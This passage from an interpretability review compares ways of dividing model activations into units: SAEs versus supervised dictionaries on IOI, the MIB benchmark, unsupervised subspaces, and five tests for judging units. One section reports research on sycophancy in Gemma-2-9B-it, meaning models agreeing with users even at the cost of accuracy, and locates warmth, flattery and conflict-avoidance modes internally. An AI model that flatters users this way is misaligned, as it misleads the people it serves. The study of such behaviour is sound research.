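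Makelov and colleagues split the composition between heads in the same way. The S-inhibition heads send the repeated name and the order of the names to L10H0's query, while L9H6 and L9H9 send it the correct name. A graph with whole heads as nodes could show both connections, but not that they carry different variables.

The researchers then trained SAEs at the same places in the model, some on IOI sentences and others on ordinary web text. When they replaced activations with the SAEs' reconstructions, the IOI-trained SAEs preserved the model's behaviour less well than the supervised dictionary, and the web-trained SAEs did even worse.

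They also tested how well each dictionary could edit one attribute. With the supervised dictionary, they swapped one vector for another, and more than 80% of the time the model made the same prediction as it did when they patched in the real activation from an altered sentence. For the SAEs, an algorithm chose the best features to change on each prompt, regardless of their meaning. With up to six changes, the IOI-trained SAEs could edit the order and, to a small extent, the correct name. The web-trained SAEs often needed 32 or more changes, and did about as well as a control SAE trained on IOI sentences but restricted to random directions.

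Many SAE features nevertheless had clear meanings that matched the known roles of their heads. So a feature can be easy to describe and still work poorly for controlling the model's behaviour.

Makelov and colleagues found two reasons for the SAEs' difficulties. In L10H0's queries, the correct and repeated names both affect the output, but the SAEs learned many features for correct names and few for repeated ones. The vectors for correct names are slightly longer, and when the researchers shortened them, the SAEs found more features for repeated names. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more features with no obvious meaning.

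These SAEs date from 2024, and the researchers didn't tune them extensively. A later benchmark compared SAEs with other units on more models and tasks.

### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with one track for circuits and another for variables inside activations. It tests Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2.5 0.5B and GPT-2 small on tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

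#### Circuits made of nodes, edges or paths

In the circuit track, each method ranks parts of the model, and the benchmark tests circuits of increasing size. A circuit's faithfulness $f$ is the share of the full model's logit difference that it recovers, measured from a baseline in which everything is ablated. If $k$ is the share of the model's edges in the circuit, the two scores are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\, dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\, dk.$$

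CPR rewards circuits that perform the task strongly, so higher is better. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behaviour, so lower is better. If a method's circuits recovered 150% at every size, it would have a good CPR of 1.5 but a poor CMD of 0.5.

On IOI in GPT-2 small, a gradient method that ranked edges had a CMD of 0.03, compared with 0.27 for a similar method that ranked nodes and 0.75 for random edges. Part of this gap arises because the benchmark counts a node as equal in size to all of its outgoing edges. The ranking can also reverse under CPR, the other score. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), which covers a later competition on the same benchmark, reports a CPR of 1.87 for the node method and 1.05 for the edge method on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 8B.

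One entry in that competition scored entire paths from input to output. On IOI, its CMD in GPT-2 small was 0.02, slightly better than the edge method's. In Qwen-2.5 0.5B, its CMD was 0.57, compared with 0.02 for the edge method. A finer unit therefore doesn't reliably give a better circuit.

#### Variables inside activations

The second track tests whether a method can find one variable in an activation and change it without changing the others. Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is the fourth option, D. In another question, the options are lettered W, X, Y and Z, and the right answer is the second, X. If a researcher patches only the answer's position from the second question into the first, the model should output B. If the researcher patches only the answer's letter, the model should output X.

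Mueller and colleagues compared five ways to choose what to patch. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace to make these interventions succeed. Three other methods start with existing directions (the activation's standard coordinates, principal components or SAE features) and train a mask to choose among them. The last method patches the whole vector. The scores are the percentage of interventions that gave the expected output, averaged over layers:

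| Variable and model | DAS subspace | Standard coordinates | Principal components | SAE features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer position, simple questions, Gemma-2 2B | 77 | 63 | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Answer position, science questions, Gemma-2 2B | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| A city's continent, Gemma-2 2B | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| A city's country, Llama-3.1 8B | 58 | 53 | 48 | 50 | 47 |
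| Carrying the one in addition, Llama-3.1 8B | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the same kind of intervention that the benchmark scores. It is fairer to compare the methods that only choose among existing directions. SAE features were meant to replace standard coordinates, but they had a lower average score than those coordinates on every variable for which they were tested.

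Those results come from the residual stream. For IOI, Mueller and colleagues looked inside attention, at the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads. They tried to separate the position signal from the name signal and measured how far the model's logit difference was from the expected value:

| What they assigned to each variable | Error for position | Error for name |
|---|---|---|
| Whole heads | 2.45 | 2.82 |
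| Standard coordinates within heads | 2.22 | 2.35 |
| DAS subspaces within heads | 2.20 | 2.08 |

Parts of heads did better than whole heads, though the improvement for position was modest. The best assignment of whole heads used L8H10 for the name and the other three for position. But Merullo and colleagues had found a direction in L8H10's output that carries position, so assigning the whole head to the name would misplace part of the position signal.

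In the 2025 competition, two extensions of DAS added a nonlinear function. On Llama-3.1 8B, the simpler one scored 84, 70 and 72 for a city's continent, country and language, compared with 75, 58 and 63 for ordinary DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough function could find almost any variable, including one the model doesn't use. The higher scores are therefore weaker evidence about the model than they seem.

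### Finding subspaces without labels

DAS requires researchers to guess the variable in advance. Huang and Hahn (2026), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for subspaces in the residual stream without labels. Their method relies on many variables having only one value at a time. For example, a token has only one previous token.

Suppose an activation contains two independent variables with ten possible values each. In a subspace that holds one of them, the activations form ten clusters, so each activation has close neighbours. In a subspace that mixes the two, they can form a hundred clusters, and the nearest neighbour is usually further away. Huang and Hahn therefore rotate the activation space to minimise the distance to the nearest neighbour within every subspace. They start with small subspaces and merge any two that still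 share too much information.

They tested the result on five pieces of information from the known IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token in layer 4. They patched each subspace in turn and used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the effects were spread. The coefficient is 0 if every subspace has the same effect and close to 1 if one subspace accounts for nearly all of the effect.

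| Units | Average Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| Their subspaces | 0.71 |
| Clusters of SAE features | 0.56 |
| Principal components, better of two versions | 0.38 |
| Random subspaces | 0.21 |

Each average combines the raw effects with two corrected versions, one for the subspace's dimension and one for its variance. On the raw effects alone, Huang and Hahn's subspaces average 0.69 and the SAE clusters average 0.68, so almost all of the advantage comes from the corrections. Correcting for size is reasonable because a large subspace can have a large effect just by containing more of the activation. Still, an unsupervised method can have a built-in advantage too. The SAE clusters had to use the subspace sizes from Huang and Hahn's method, and the researchers picked that method's settings using these same five tests.

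Huang and Hahn also tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts that contradict its knowledge, such as a text in which Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature. One 256-dimensional subspace affected whether the model answered from memory, and a separate 64-dimensional subspace affected whether it copied from the text. Since the subspaces are the same for every prompt, Huang and Hahn suggest using the weights to work out which ones each head reads from and writes to. That would connect the subspaces to attention, which the method doesn't yet explain.

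### When the levels disagree

A behaviour can look localized in one kind of unit and spread out in another. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) found this for sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users even when this makes their answers less accurate, in *Gotta Catch them all*. They tested Gemma-2-9B-it in 948 situations with social pressure to agree. In each, they told the model to play someone who agrees out of warmth, someone who flatters to win approval, someone who avoids conflict, or a neutral person.

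The three sycophantic modes produced similar text. A judge model that had to choose among five personas, including an explicitly anti-sycophantic one, was right only 57.8% of the time. But from layer 14 on, a linear classifier trained on the last token's residual stream separated the modes perfectly.

For each mode, the researchers subtracted the neutral activation from the mode's activation in the same situation and applied PCA to the differences. They added the mode's average shift along the top eight directions to neutral runs. In a separate test, they removed the mode's top 32 directions from runs in that mode. They also ablated the 96 heads in six layers one at a time. They counted a head as dedicated to a mode if ablating it changed that mode's predictions more than 1.5 times as much as those of the other modes.

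| | Warmth | Flattery | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in behaviour recovered by adding 8 directions at layer 18 | 86% | 98% | 40% |
| Share of layer 22's effect lost by removing 32 directions | 6.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Dedicated heads | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of the full-layer effect lost by ablating the top ten heads together | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Flattery has the most compact representation by the first measure, but no dedicated head. This is possible because the residual stream contains only the sum of what the heads write. Suppose twenty heads each write $0.05\,v$, where $v$ is the direction for flattery. Together they write $v$. Adding $v$ to a neutral run therefore reproduces the whole effect, but ablating any one head removes only 5% of it. PCA on the residual stream would find one direction, just as it would if a single head had written all of $v$.

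Removing the directions may have had little effect because the researchers removed them only at the last token and in one layer. The instructions to flatter were still present at earlier tokens, where heads in later layers could read them again.

The evidence that flattery is the most compact mode is weaker than it appears from the 98% figure. With only one direction, the researchers recovered 36% of the shift for flattery and 65% for warmth, though the results for warmth varied much more between situations. After they removed ten directions, a classifier identified flattery 29% of the time, conflict avoidance 31% and warmth 41%. The average is about a third, which is what guessing among the three modes would give, so these differences are poor evidence of compactness.

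The head result also has limits. The 96 heads come from six of the model's 42 layers, so a head dedicated to flattery could exist in another layer. The warmth heads don't form a strongly localized circuit, since even the top ten account for less than 5% of the effect. Jain and colleagues suggest that intervening on particular heads might work for warmth, while flattery and conflict avoidance might need changes to the residual stream. They haven't yet shown they can steer the model from one mode to another.

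### Five tests for a unit

These comparisons and the earlier ones use five main kinds of test:

| Test | A unit passes if | Units it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | The units add up to the model's own values, or can replace them without changing its behaviour | Heads and singular directions, which add up exactly |
| Targeted intervention | Changing the unit changes one variable and leaves the others alone | Subspaces trained on that variable |
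| Prediction on new inputs | What researchers learned about the unit holds on inputs they didn't use to find it | Units that represent a whole variable rather than one value of it |
| Stability | The same unit appears when researchers repeat the analysis or retrain the model | Heads and singular directions if only the analysis is repeated |
| Length of description | A few units are enough to explain an activation or make an edit | Supervised dictionaries on their own task |

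A reconstruction test can rule out a poor dictionary, but it can't help us choose between heads and singular directions, because both pass automatically. The result also depends on the text. A supervised IOI dictionary reconstructs IOI sentences well because they differ in only a few ways, but it is useless on computer code.

Supervised methods have their clearest advantage in tests of targeted intervention. Researchers can reduce this advantage by giving every method the same labels, as MIB partly does with its masks. They also need controls for the subspace-patching illusion, in which a patch activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Even a whole head that is clearly important for the task often fails the targeted intervention test because it carries several variables.

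MIB's private IOI test is harder for supervised methods because it uses names and objects that don't appear in the public data. A subspace fitted only to particular names would do badly on it. A dictionary with one vector per name has no vector for a new name, but a subspace for "the repeated name" might still work.

How stable a unit appears depends on whether researchers repeat the analysis or retrain the model. Heads stay the same across analyses of one model, but earlier work found that they vary between models trained from different random starting points, while the residual stream is comparatively stable. SAEs can vary even on one model, although when Makelov and colleagues changed the random seed or the training data, the features for name order were more similar than chance. Similar features aren't necessarily good units, because a training objective can produce the same kind of mistake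 every time. In a toy model, an SAE with many random features could achieve a lower training loss than one with the two correct features, even with unlimited data.

The length of a description is easy to misjudge because it can be counted in several ways. The supervised IOI dictionary uses three vectors per activation and changes one for each edit, but it needs a separate vector for every name in each role. A web-trained SAE has to cover all kinds of text, so it is at a disadvantage when the test counts only the features needed for IOI. A list of 26 heads is shorter than either, but it leaves out what each head reads and writes. Comparing lengths is fair only if the descriptions cover the same inputs and predict the model's behaviour equally well.
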